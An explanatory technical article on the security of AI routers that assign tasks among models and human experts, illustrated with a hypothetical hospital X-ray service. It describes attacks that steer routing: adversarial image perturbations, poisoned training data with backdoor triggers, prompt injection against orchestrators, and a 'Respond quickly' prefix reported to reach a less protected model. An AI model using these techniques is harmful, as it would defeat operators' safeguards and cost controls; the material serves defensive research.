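# Security of AI systems that route tasks among models and human experts

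## How a router chooses among models and human experts

Many AI services use several models, some cheap and some expensive, and often human experts as well. A *router* chooses which of them will handle each incoming task. An *agent* is anything that can receive a task from the router, whether a language model, a software agent or a human expert. An attacker who can steer the router's choices can run up the operator's bill, obtain a weaker answer, reach a model with fewer safeguards or overload the best agent, all without attacking any agent directly. A system has routing integrity if an attacker cannot push the router's choices outside the operator's stated policy. Whether a system has this property depends a good deal on how its router makes those choices.

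A hypothetical hospital service reads chest X-rays. Each case is an image with a short note from the referring doctor. The router can send the case to a general model, which handles any medical question at low cost; to a specialist model for chest images, which costs more per case; or to a radiologist, who costs the most and has little time. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division of labour in healthcare, in which an AI diagnostic model handles routine cases and human specialists handle unusual ones, such as anomalous images.

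Operators usually build routers to save money. When *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) set out what became a standard routing method, a million output tokens (word fragments) cost $1.25 from Anthropic's small model Claude 3 Haiku and $75 from its large model Opus. Paying sixty times as much for an easy question is wasteful, but the small model may answer a hard one badly. These costs add up in software agents, where one task can involve dozens of model calls. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* points out that many of those calls are routine, such as choosing the next tool or summarizing what the last one returned. Operators also route for speed, since cheaper models tend to be faster. Some route only for expertise, because models differ in what they are good at. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) notes that several router designs aim only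 at better answers and ignore cost.

### A score and a threshold

The simplest router chooses between a strong model, which is more capable and more expensive, and a weak one. For chest images in the hospital, the specialist model is the strong one and the general model is the weak one.

RouteLLM uses a scorer and a threshold. For each query $q$, the scorer estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's, written $P(\text{win}_s \mid q)$. The query goes to the strong model if $P(\text{win}_s \mid q) \ge \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a threshold between 0 and 1, and to the weak model otherwise. Raising $\alpha$ saves money because fewer queries go to the more expensive strong model.

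The scorer learns from comparisons between models' answers. Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Votes on each pair of models were scarce (under 0.1% of the total, on average), so the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers, treating the top two tiers as "strong" and the third as "weak". They also had GPT-4 judge about 120,000 further comparisons, for around $700. They built four scorers from this data. The lightest needs no training and gives more weight to past votes on similar queries. The heaviest is a language model with eight billion parameters. All four use only the text of the query and run before either model responds.

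A router that chooses a model before seeing any answer differs from a *cascade*, such as the 2023 system FrugalGPT. A cascade sends the query to the cheapest model, checks the answer, and moves to a more expensive model if the answer looks poor. The decision is based on an actual answer, but a hard query then requires several model calls and takes longer.

Operators must choose $\alpha$ themselves, and they usually do so to fit a budget, such as sending a fifth of the traffic to the strong model. The hospital could run the scorer on 1,000 recent cases, sort the scores from high to low and find the 200th. If that score is 0.62, then setting $\alpha = 0.62$ sends 20% of the sample to the specialist model. A new case scoring 0.70 goes to the specialist model, and one scoring 0.55 goes to the general model.

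Shafran and colleagues describe this calibration as normal practice in deployments, and they write the policy behind it as a condition that the fraction of queries reaching the strong model, over a run of queries, stays at or below some limit $\epsilon$. The calibration fixes only a score threshold, so it meets that condition reliably only while live cases resemble the sample. If 35% of cases in a winter flu season score above 0.62, then 35% go to the specialist model and the hospital overspends, even though every component is working as designed.

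Picking the budget requires some measure of what the strong model's share buys. RouteLLM uses the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{router's quality} - \text{weak model's quality}}{\text{strong model's quality} - \text{weak model's quality}}$$

A router that always picks the weak model scores 0, and one that always picks the strong model scores 1 while saving nothing. In one of the paper's examples, with GPT-4 as the strong model and the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, a router recovered half the performance gap between them by sending about 37% of queries to GPT-4. Random routing would have had to send 50%, so using the scorer reduced GPT-4's share of queries by about 13 percentage points.

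How much money routing saves depends heavily on the workload. The abstract of RouteLLM reports a more than twofold saving. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) breaks that figure down by benchmark: about 3.66-fold on MT Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, but only 1.49-fold on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 1.41-fold on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU. A hospital would have to measure the saving on its own cases.

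The threshold rule estimates which model is more likely to give the better answer, but not how much harm a worse answer would do. It also compares only two models, so it needs another cutoff to route cases to the radiologist.

### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* handles any number of agents and compares them all on a single scale of cost. It descends from C. K. Chow's 1970 result on when a classifier should decline to answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel gave it its modern form in 2018, with a system that learns when to answer and when to pass the case to an expert. Researchers in this field call the router a *rejector*, because a model that defers is rejecting the case. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) contrasts the approach with a plain confidence threshold, where a model hands over a case whenever it is unsure. Unlike the threshold,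 learning to defer also considers the expert's reliability, and so whether the expert would do any better.

The starting point is a cost for each agent on each case. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, define it as the loss from the agent's answer (for example, 1 if the diagnosis is wrong and 0 if it is right) plus a fixed fee for consulting that agent. Write $c_j(x,y)$ for the cost of agent $j$ on a case $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, and $r(x)$ for the agent that the router picks. The *deferral loss* is then

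$$\ell_{\text{def}}(r; x, y) = \sum_{j} c_j(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=j\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=j\}$ equals 1 if the router chose agent $j$ and 0 otherwise. The deferral loss multiplies each agent's cost by its indicator and adds the results, so it equals the cost of the agent the router chose.

When a case arrives, nobody yet has the correct answer, so the router has to go by expected costs given the input. The best possible router picks the agent for which that expected cost is lowest. Suppose that for one X-ray the figures are as follows, with a wrong diagnosis costing 1:

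| Agent | Chance of a wrong diagnosis | Fee | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Specialist model | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Radiologist | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The router should choose the specialist model, which gives an expected loss of (0 × 0.30) + (1 × 0.10) + (0 × 0.15) = 0.10. Sending the case to the radiologist instead would raise the expected loss by 0.05, and sending it to the general model would raise it by 0.20.

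The radiologist is the most accurate of the three but does not get the case, because "best" here means the lowest total of errors and fees on a common scale set by the hospital. If the hospital lowered the radiologist's fee to 0.05, the radiologist's total would drop to 0.07 and the router would send the case to the radiologist. The fees are therefore a policy choice, and a router can be optimal under a bad policy. The formula also has no term for how many cases the radiologist already has waiting.

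The indicator jumps between 0 and 1, which gives the usual training methods no slope to follow, so researchers train such a router by minimizing a smooth stand-in called a *surrogate loss*. In the standard version, the router gives each agent a score and converts the scores into shares that sum to one. Training rewards putting share on an agent in proportion to $C_0 - c_j$, where $C_0$ is a ceiling on the possible cost, so lower-cost agents get more weight. With a ceiling of 1.2 (enough to cover a wrong answer plus the radiologist's fee), the weights in the example are 0.90, 1.10 and 1.05, and a perfectly trained router would settle on shares of about 30% for the general model, 36% for the specialist and 34% for the radiologist. The router correctly sends the case to the specialist, which has the highest share, but the margin is less than two percentage points.

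A surrogate is worth using only if minimizing it also minimizes the real loss, a property called *consistency*. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag gave the first method proven to have this property. For the surrogate just described, Montreuil and colleagues state that if the surrogate loss is within $u$ of its minimum, the deferral loss is within $2\sqrt{C_0 u}$ of its own. With the ceiling $C_0$ at 1.2, getting within 0.001 on the surrogate guarantees an average excess deferral loss of no more than about 0.07. This guarantee is loose when the agents are 0.05 apart, and it covers only the average over cases drawn from the same source as the training data, not any single case or one that someone has deliberately altered.

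The same authors extend the method to choosing what information to send with the case, which real services also have to decide. Suppose that fetching a patient's earlier scans costs 0.02 and cuts the general model's chance of error from 0.29 to 0.05, but doesn't help the specialist model or the radiologist. The general model with the earlier scans then costs 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.08, less than the specialist model's 0.10, so the case should go to the general model, which looked like the worst agent without the scans. The router should therefore find the lowest-cost option for each agent, including sending no extra information, before it compares agents.

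### Training the router with the model, or after it

Learning to defer comes in two forms, and they differ in what the training is allowed to change.

In *one-stage* training, the model and the router learn together, as in Madras and colleagues' 2018 work. This lets the model adapt to the division of labour. If the router is going to pass faint fractures to the radiologist, the model doesn't need to get good at them and can improve on the cases it keeps. The drawback is that the model and router then depend on each other. If the router sends the model a faint fracture by mistake, the model may not have learned to detect it.

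In *two-stage* training, the agents already exist and only the router learns. Mao and colleagues gave the first such method with consistency guarantees, for classification, in 2023. The hospital would almost certainly use two-stage training, because it cannot retrain the models it buys from vendors, or retrain the radiologist to suit a router. The 2025 paper by Montreuil and colleagues uses two-stage training throughout, with a fixed primary model and any number of fixed experts.

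Two-stage training needs records that show how each agent would have done on each case. The hospital can easily get these for models by running every old case through them. Human records are harder to get because someone has to pay a radiologist to read cases that a model could have handled. Without those readings, the router can't learn when the radiologist does better. The records can also go out of date. If the vendor updates the specialist model, the router keeps choosing based on the old version's results until someone retrains it. Even the list of agents may change during the day. Montreuil lists this as an open problem, noting that classical formulations assume a fixed set of experts, whereas doctors are available only at certain times and cloud models come and go.

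### Orchestrators that read descriptions

Some routers need no training on past cases. Each agent publishes a short description of what it can do, called an agent card, and a language model reads the request and the cards and picks the best match. A language model in this role is called an *orchestrator*. It usually has other tasks besides routing, such as splitting a task into parts or reading the agents' replies. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues, 2025) names Google's Agent Development Kit and Amazon's Multi-Agent Orchestrator as common implementations.

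This method is appealing because an operator can add an agent by writing a paragraph about it, but the router's choice can only be as good as that description. Trombino and colleagues give the example of an office with two agents. One handles desks, monitors, meeting rooms and other "office infrastructure", and the other handles "IT infrastructure", including malfunctions and application errors. An employee writes that their badge has stopped working. In many organizations the office team handles badges, but neither description mentions them, and "doesn't work" sounds technical, so the request tends to go to tech support. The hospital could have the same problem with a specialist model whose description mentions lungs but not ribs.

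The paper lists three weaknesses of the approach: descriptions omit things the agent can do, descriptions overlap, and putting all of them into every prompt costs money and adds confusion. Longer descriptions fill individual gaps but make prompts more expensive and confusing. They can also move sensitive details from the agent that should hold them into the orchestrator's prompt. The paper proposes asking the agents instead. If the orchestrator's confidence in its top match falls below a threshold, it sends the query to all the candidates in parallel. Each candidate searches its own private documents and replies with little more than yes or no. The orchestrator stores the outcome and reuses it for similar queries. In the paper's benchmarks, this method routed queries more accurately than descriptions alone. It also makes the choice depend partly on what agents report about themselves and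 partly on old choices.

An orchestrator has no explicit cost for each agent unless someone writes one into its instructions. A deferral loss includes these costs as numbers, so the hospital can dispute the 0.10 and the 0.15. If an orchestrator has no such numbers, the hospital can examine only its prompt, the agent descriptions and the choice it made.

### Routers in use in late 2026

Commercial routers now borrow from all of these designs. Microsoft's model router, as the company described it on November 18, 2026, chooses among more than 40 models from providers including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It first removes models that cannot serve the request, for example because they do not accept images. It then reads the system message, tool definitions and conversation so far, estimates how well each remaining model would answer, and picks one based on whether the customer has asked for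 quality, low cost or a balance. A preview feature can keep a conversation on its current model while that model's stored copy of the prompt is probably still usable. This saves money but also lets one choice carry over to later messages. Each response names the model that produced it, so customers can trace the router's choices.

Cloudflare launched its Auto Router on September 30, 2026. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that rates the complexity of each request and weighs expected quality against token costs. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that the classifier, still in public beta, also scores ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. Scoring the stakes partly corrects a pure win-probability rule, which ignores them. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points lower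 than when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 handled every request, at a third of the cost. Whether that is a good trade depends on the task, and for chest X-rays it probably is not. Practitioners have also asked how reliable the stakes rating is in a long agent session, where the message that made the task important may be far back.

OpenAI has cut back automatic routing in ChatGPT, its consumer product. GPT-5 launched there with a router that decided when a question needed slower, more careful reasoning. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes* reports that some users found the router opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected it existed to push expensive requests onto cheaper models. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and the $5 plan; The Decoder reported that the slower answers had reduced daily use. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*,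 on September 14, 2026, the company also retired automatic switching from Instant mode to Thinking mode for Plus and Pro subscribers, who now choose the mode themselves. ChatGPT Business still has a setting for automatic switching, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

For everyone on those plans, ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety reasons. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained an early version in a September 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. When a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics, the system may switch to a model that handles them with more care, one message at a time, and then switch back. A mistake by this router can leave a person in distress talking to a model that OpenAI had judged less suitable for the conversation, whereas a mistake by a router designed to save money wastes money or lowers quality.

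## What it means for a routing decision to be secure

A router can choose badly without anyone attacking it, so a definition of secure routing has to start from what the operator wanted. Shafran and colleagues gave such a definition in 2025 and called the property *control plane integrity*, after the networking term for the part of a system that decides where traffic goes. For routers, it is the same as routing integrity.

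### A policy as a condition on the record

The definition uses a record of which agent received which input. For $n$ requests, the record is a list of pairs $(x_1,i_1),\dots,(x_n,i_n)$, where $x_j$ is an input and $i_j$ is the agent that received it. The operator's policy is a condition $\mathcal{P}$ that is either true or false of the whole list. Shafran and colleagues' cap on the strong model's share, described earlier, is one such condition. With $s$ for the strong model and $\epsilon$ for the limit:

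$$\mathcal{P} \text{ is true if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{i_j=s\}\le\epsilon$$

Under the hospital's 20% cap, the condition becomes false when the specialist model receives its 201st case out of 1,000.

In the basic version of an attack, the attacker may submit any inputs and succeeds if the condition is false. In a harder version, called *input adaptation*, the attacker starts with a given set of requests and must alter them while keeping either the requests or their answers close to the originals. A customer who wants the strong model to answer real questions faces the harder version.

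A cap is easy to check, but sending every case to the general model satisfies it. An attacker who pushes collapsed-lung cases down to the general model therefore has not broken the policy. Shafran and colleagues found that added text can push queries in that direction too. Because $\mathcal{P}$ can refer to inputs as well as agents, the hospital can also require every case with a suspected collapsed lung to go to the specialist model or the radiologist.

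*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* gives a reason to write such conditions down rather than rely on average quality. Suppose the strong model is always right and the cheap model is right 99% of the time, but all the cheap model's errors fall on one type of question about drug interactions. Sending everything to the cheap model meets a target of "99% of the strong model's quality" but fails every patient who asks that type of question. The paper considers a quality floor for each group of requests, but notes that a direct restriction on routing is clearer where the strong model is mandatory.

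### Correct answers from the wrong agent

Routing attacks resemble *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The techniques overlap, and Montreuil and colleagues define attacks on learning-to-defer routers in much the same mathematical form. In their definition, an altered input sends the case either to any unintended agent or to one the attacker chose. But a routing attacker wants to change which agent handles the case, and may want the answer to stay the same.

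Suppose someone adds text to the notes on routine X-rays so that they all go to the specialist model. Every diagnosis is correct, but the hospital pays three times the usual fee for each. Shafran and colleagues used this kind of attack on Unify, a commercial router, and raised the cost of 72 benchmark questions from $0.13 to about $0.22. In their tests on open-source routers, the answers were mostly no worse, and on school mathematics they improved because a better model was giving them. An operator who monitors only answer quality will miss this kind of attack. Likewise, according to *Smart Model Routing*, only an audit of costs or traffic shares will reveal that a router is overusing the expensive model by mistake.

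*Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions in place of the developer's. It can break routing integrity when the router is an orchestrator, because an orchestrator follows instructions. A trained scorer does not follow instructions, so attacks on scorers usually need a different method. Injection can also do harm without changing the routing, for example when the right agent receives a task and then obeys a command hidden inside it.

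Honest misrouting is harder to separate from an attack, because the two can leave identical records. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports that harmful queries tended to go to the weak model, and that 45 of 48 such samples closely resembled examples in the router's training data. The paper suggests a possible backdoor attack. A simpler explanation is that the router learned a pattern that nobody had planted in its data. In either case, a person with a harmful request reaches the weak model without adding anything to the prompt. If the operator's policy reserves such requests for a better-protected model, the system lacks routing integrity even if nobody has tampered with it.

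### What attackers want

| Aim | Likely attacker | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the victim's costs | Competitor or saboteur | Easy tasks go to expensive agents |
| Get strong-model answers at weak-model prices | Paying customer | One customer's tasks go to expensive agents |
| Degrade quality | Someone who can alter other people's requests | Hard tasks go to weak agents |
| Reach a less protected model | Malicious user | Harmful requests avoid the best safeguards |
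| Steer paid work to an accomplice | Provider of an agent | Tasks go to an agent that has not earned them |
| Cause overload | Saboteur | Tasks pile up at one agent |

The two attacks on cost look alike in the record but constrain the attacker differently. Shafran and colleagues describe the customer's version as arbitrage. An application charges $X$ per query, less than the price $Y$ of using the strong model directly, because it expects to send most queries to a cheaper model. If $X$ is one cent and $Y$ is four, a customer who gets every query sent to the strong model gains three cents per query. This customer needs useful answers, so the added text must not spoil them, whereas a saboteur can send junk because the answers don't matter.

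*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) adds the aims of degrading quality and bypassing safeguards. As an example of bypassing safeguards, it cites a reported case in which an attacker put "Respond quickly" before a harmful request to ChatGPT. GPT-5's router sent the request to a faster, less protected model, which answered it. For attacks on quality, the paper assumes a go-between who intercepts honest users' requests and adds text to them. That is a demanding assumption, since anyone in that position could also change the question itself. Rerouting would mainly appeal to a go-between who wants the damage to look like ordinary poor service.

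An accomplice attack comes from inside the system. An agent's provider earns money for each task, so it gains whenever the router picks its agent over a better one. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a study of agent cards, tests attacks including manipulated rankings and false claims about skills.

An attacker's goal can be overload itself. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes such an attack inside a single model. Many large models contain a *mixture of experts*, a set of subnetworks with a small internal router that picks a few of them for each token. The attack alters this router so that a secret trigger sends tokens to experts on one chosen part of the hardware, which becomes overloaded and lags behind the rest. Routers that choose among separate agents are a different kind, but an attacker could similarly overload a hospital's only radiologist by causing too many cases to be sent to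 them.

### What attackers can touch, and what they know

Most attackers can change only the input, and often only part of it. Shafran and colleagues assume that the attacker controls a stretch of text inside a longer prompt, as a chatbot's user does. In the hospital, that text might be the referring doctor's note, or a description of symptoms the doctor pasted from a patient's email.

A provider can also write the agent description that an orchestrator reads, and can control its agent's replies. In a cascade, a poor reply that passes the check keeps the task from moving up to a better model. Some proposed routers depend on agents' reports by design. In the auction described in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026), each provider submits its own estimate of its costs and of the chance that its answer will be accepted.

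Attackers also differ in what they know about the router, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels. A *white-box* attacker has the router's internal parameters and can compute which added text would change its choice. A *gray-box* attacker sees the router's scores and can vary the text until they change. A *box-free* attacker knows nothing about the router, but can collect difficult-looking questions, ask a language model what they have in common, and turn that into a trigger. Shafran and colleagues add an attacker who develops the text on a substitute router trained on similar data and then uses it on the real one, with no prior contact with the target. RouteLLM's code and trained routers are public, so a substitute is easy to find, and keeping a router's design secret offers limited protection.

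### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can influence a router's training data may be able to plant a *backdoor*, which lets the router behave normally until a trigger appears. Routers trained on public votes seem vulnerable to this because anyone can vote, and a malicious vote for a worse answer may look like a difference in taste.

Direct evidence is thin. The main test appears to be that of Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*. They started with the Chatbot Arena votes and 30% of the GPT-4 judgments behind RouteLLM. They picked the 10% of examples on which the strong model had the least advantage, added copies that began with a meaningless three-word trigger, and labelled the copies as wins for the strong model. Then they trained three of RouteLLM's routers on the result:

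| Router | Triggered queries sent to the strong model | Loss of routing accuracy on normal queries |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 97.93% | 4.79% |
| Matrix factorization (a small trained scorer) | 85.91% | 0.20% |
| Similarity to past queries (no trained parameters) | 0% | 0% |

The small trained scorer may be the most worrying of the three, because the backdoor worked and left almost no trace in normal use. The similarity router resisted even a 25-token trigger, which succeeded only 1.31% of the time. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the router has no trained parameters to corrupt and cannot easily distinguish triggered queries from clean ones. But the resistance applies only to poisoning. Shafran and colleagues steered the same type of router with optimized text in the request.

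Lin and colleagues edited a data file rather than casting votes on a live website. In a set of 80,000 votes, 10% would be 8,000. A real attacker would also have to guess which of Chatbot Arena's anonymous answers came from the strong model, whereas the researchers could write in the label. But an attacker may need less than 10%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that, for language models in general, the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly the same as the training set grows. Whether that holds for routers is unknown, and there seems to be no published poisoning test of a learning-to-defer system.

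An attacker could also exploit a router that learns from its own past decisions. If the hospital retrained its router every month on the outcomes of recent cases, an attacker could submit cases designed to make one agent look better or worse. *Smart Model Routing* raises this possibility and notes that none of the routing systems it reviews addresses it, because all of them are described as training on a fixed dataset. Retraining can also perpetuate mistakes without an attacker. If a router rarely sends some type of case to the specialist model, it collects little evidence that the specialist would have done better, so the next version repeats the mistake.

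### Hard examples

Whether an event counts as an attack might depend on someone's intent, a breach of the policy, or a bad outcome. Shafran and colleagues' condition refers only to the record, so under their formal definition an attack is a breach of the policy. They also give a less formal version, in which integrity holds if an adversarial user "cannot influence routing decisions". Taken literally, this is too strict, because anyone who asks a harder question influences the router.

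If the policy is to send difficult questions to the strong model, a user who truthfully says that a question is difficult helps the router follow that policy. This is not an attack, even if the strong model then gets the answer wrong.

Another user may type the same sentence about an easy question. Only the intent and the facts differ, and the router has access to neither. The lie may not get the query sent to the strong model, however. Shafran and colleagues tested four wordings of an instruction to treat the query as complex, on three benchmarks. With the matrix factorization router, no wording moved any query up to the strong model, and between 31% and 100% of the queries that would have gone there went to the weak model instead. With a small text classifier as the router, one wording moved nearly every query up to the strong model.

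*Smart Model Routing* recommends basing decisions on information that the application controls, such as the type of task or the customer's account tier, and not letting users' text relax the rules. Users then gain nothing by lying about difficulty, but the router also ignores honest information that a hospital, for example, would want it to use, such as a doctor's note that a case is urgent. Shafran and colleagues consider setting a separate threshold for each user, which would keep the share of each user's queries sent to the strong model roughly constant. This would penalize people whose questions really are hard, and an attacker could get around it by opening new accounts.

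Whether a provider's bold advertising makes a routing decision insecure depends on how the operator worded the policy. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) tested how descriptions affect an agent's choice of skills, which are packages of instructions it can load for a task. In 2,000 trials per model, the agent chose between two skills that differed only in their descriptions. All four ways of rewriting a description made the agent choose the rewritten skill more often. If the operator's policy is to pick the agent with the best description, a provider who rewrites its description this way hasn't violated the policy, and the policy itself is the weakness. If the policy is to pick the cheapest agent whose *measured* accuracy is at least 91%, an advertisement that wins work for an agent with 88% accuracy causes a breach.

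An operator can get closer to the second policy by measuring quality while routing queries. The platform in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) estimates each provider's quality from the queries it routes, and gradually shifts work to the most cost-competitive provider that meets a set standard. The reverse auction is designed to remove the motive to exaggerate. Honest reporting is provably a provider's best strategy in the auction, under assumptions about what providers believe about how their answers are evaluated. Both methods depend on evaluating answers correctly, which gives a dishonest provider a reason to target the evaluator.

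In the winter flu season described earlier, genuine cases pushed the specialist model's share to 35%, breaking the 20% cap without any attack. Suppose that in a normal month, with 1,000 honest cases and 200 of them above the threshold, a saboteur submits 250 real, difficult X-rays from a public archive. The specialist model then receives 450 of 1,250 cases, or 36%. This is an attack because someone chose the inputs to break the policy, but it involves no trigger or false statement, and its record looks almost the same as the flu season's. Knowing the intent helps operators decide whether to block an account or buy more capacity, but it doesn't help the router with the next case.

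A score threshold cannot hold the cap against a run of hard cases, so the hospital might instead use a counter that stops sending cases to the specialist model once it has received its 20%. The specialist model then has 250 places for 450 cases. If the cases arrive in random order, about 89 of the 200 honest ones go to the general model, perhaps including some patients with collapsed lungs. The hospital would stay within the cap but could break its rule about collapsed lungs, so a usable policy has to state which condition takes priority when it cannot meet both. If the hospital lets suspected collapsed lungs exceed the cap, a saboteur can still raise its bill but cannot use the counter to push those patients to the general model.

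## Altered inputs that send a case to the wrong model or expert

A router that reads images is vulnerable to adversarial examples, just as an image classifier is. Montreuil and colleagues made the first comprehensive study of this weakness in their 2025 paper on two-stage learning to defer. Their attacks sent most cases to the wrong agent in some tests, and they proposed a way to train routers to resist such attacks.

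### What the attacker may change

The attacker starts with a genuine input $x$ and may replace it with any input $x'$ that is close enough to it. The set of allowed replacements is

$$B_p(x,\gamma)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\gamma\}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the limit and $p$ determines how distance is measured. In the image experiments, distance means the largest change to any single color value, and the limit is 8/255. Color values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift any or all of them by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. On one of the hospital's X-rays, the attacker could change a pixel with a gray value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and a radiologist would probably not notice.

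This definition suits images and tables of numbers but not a referring doctor's note, because adding a sentence is not a small numerical change. Text triggers therefore need separate treatment.

The researchers used *projected gradient descent* to find a harmful change. The attacker calculates which way each pixel should move to shift the router's scores, moves every pixel a little, pulls back any that pass the limit, and repeats. This requires access to the router's internal parameters, so it is a white-box attack.

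### The aggregated cost

Both the attacks and the defense give each agent a weight called the *aggregated cost*, which is the sum of all the other agents' costs:

$$\tau_j=\sum_{i\neq j}c_i$$

For the X-ray in the earlier example, the weights are:

| Agent | Expected cost | Aggregated cost |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| Specialist model | 0.10 | 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 |
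| Radiologist | 0.15 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 |

The agent with the lowest cost gets the largest weight. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.10, gives the shares a perfectly trained router would assign: about 23% for the general model, 41% for the specialist and 36% for the radiologist. The weighting described earlier, which subtracts each cost from a ceiling, ranks the agents in the same order but gives the specialist a narrower lead.

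In training, the weights come from each agent's answers. If the general model misread a past X-ray and the other two agents read it correctly, the costs are 1.01, 0.03 and 0.13, and the weights are 0.16, 1.14 and 1.04. The figures in the table are averages over many similar cases.

### Pulling a case in and pushing a case away

In a *targeted attack*, the attacker picks an agent and looks for the altered input that draws the router to it most strongly. With $j_t$ for the chosen agent and $\Phi(r,x',j)$ for the surrogate loss that measures how far router $r$ is from choosing agent $j$, the attacker minimizes

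$$\tau_{j_t}\,\Phi(r,x',j_t)$$

In the standard version, $\Phi$ is minus the logarithm of the agent's share, so the attacker is raising that share. The weight $\tau_{j_t}$ is fixed for each case and doesn't affect which alteration works best. The accomplice attack described earlier could take this form. Montreuil and colleagues suggest that the accomplice who gains the extra work could be a specialist doctor or an outside provider.

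In an *untargeted attack*, the attacker only wants the case to leave its best agent, and maximizes the weighted sum over all agents:

$$\sum_j \tau_j\,\Phi(r,x',j)$$

The best agent has the largest weight, so lowering its share usually raises the sum quickly. Suppose altering an X-ray changes the shares from 23%, 41% and 36% to 60%, 15% and 25%. The sum rises from 1.18 to 1.54, and the X-ray goes to the general model, which raises the expected cost from 0.10 to 0.30.

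This sum is an imperfect measure of harm. Shares of 2%, 96% and 2% give an even higher value, 2.56, although the X-ray still correctly goes to the specialist model. An untargeted attack can therefore raise the sum just by making the router more confident in the right choice. In two of the paper's three experiments, a targeted attack did more damage to the undefended router than the untargeted one, so the untargeted results are not a worst case.

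An untargeted attacker also has to know more than a targeted one, who needs to know only the router. The weights depend on the correct answer and on every agent's answer, so someone attacking the hospital this way would need to know the diagnosis and what the radiologist would answer.

### How SARD trains a router

The defense is called SARD, for *smooth adversarial regularized deferral*. It changes how the router learns and leaves the agents alone.

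Montreuil and colleagues begin by rewriting the deferral loss. The usual form charges the router the cost of the agent it chose. An equivalent form charges it the aggregated cost of every agent it did *not* choose, then subtracts a constant:

$$\ell_{\text{def}}=\sum_j \tau_j\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)\neq j\}-(J-1)\sum_j c_j$$

$J$, the number of agents besides the main model, is 2 in the hospital. If the router chooses the specialist model, the loss is 0.25 + 0.40 − 0.55 = 0.10, the same as before.

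The *worst-case deferral loss* then asks, separately for each agent, whether any allowed change to the input would make the router choose someone else:

$$\tilde\ell_{\text{def}}=\sum_j \tau_j\,\sup_{x'_j\in B_p(x,\gamma)}\mathbf{1}\{r(x'_j)\neq j\}-(J-1)\sum_j c_j$$

The symbol "sup" means the highest value over all allowed alterations. If the router picks the specialist model for the original X-ray and every allowed alteration of it, the loss stays at 0.10. If one alteration changes the router's choice, all three weights count and the loss rises to 1.10 − 0.55 = 0.55.

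That figure is higher than any real attack could cause, because an altered X-ray can at worst be sent to the general model, at a cost of 0.30. The loss also treats all instability alike. Suppose a router picks the specialist, and an attacker could push it to the radiologist but not to the general model. The worst real cost is 0.15, but the loss is 0.55. For a router that always picks the general model, the loss is only 0.30. The loss therefore favors a stable bad choice over a good one that an attacker could shift to the next-best agent, which may be one reason the defended routers do worse on unaltered inputs.

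Like the ordinary deferral loss, this one jumps between values, so nobody can minimize it directly. Montreuil and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. They first replace each jump with a ramp. The penalty is at its maximum when an agent's lead over a rival is zero or less, then falls in a straight line to zero as the lead grows to a chosen margin $\rho$. The ramp has a slope, but it isn't convex (bowl-shaped), so training can get stuck at a poor solution.

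The final version is smooth and convex in the router's scores:

$$\tilde\Phi(r,x,j)=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{r}{\rho},x,j\right)+\nu\sup_{x'_j\in B_p(x,\gamma)}\left\|\Delta_r(x'_j,j)-\Delta_r(x,j)\right\|_2$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary surrogate loss, with the scores divided by $\rho$. The other term penalizes score changes near the input, and $\nu$ sets the penalty's weight. The vector $\Delta_r(x,j)$ lists the differences between agent $j$'s score and each other agent's score.

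Suppose the router scores an X-ray 1.0 for the general model, 2.0 for the specialist and 1.8 for the radiologist. The specialist leads the general model by 1.0 and the radiologist by 0.2. The most disruptive alteration changes the scores to 1.4, 1.7 and 1.9, so the specialist leads the general model by 0.3 and trails the radiologist by 0.2. These differences have fallen by 0.7 and 0.4, a combined change of $\sqrt{0.7^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.81$. With $\nu = 0.01$, the penalty is about 0.008. To reduce the penalty, the router has to learn scores that stay nearly the same across all allowed versions of the image.

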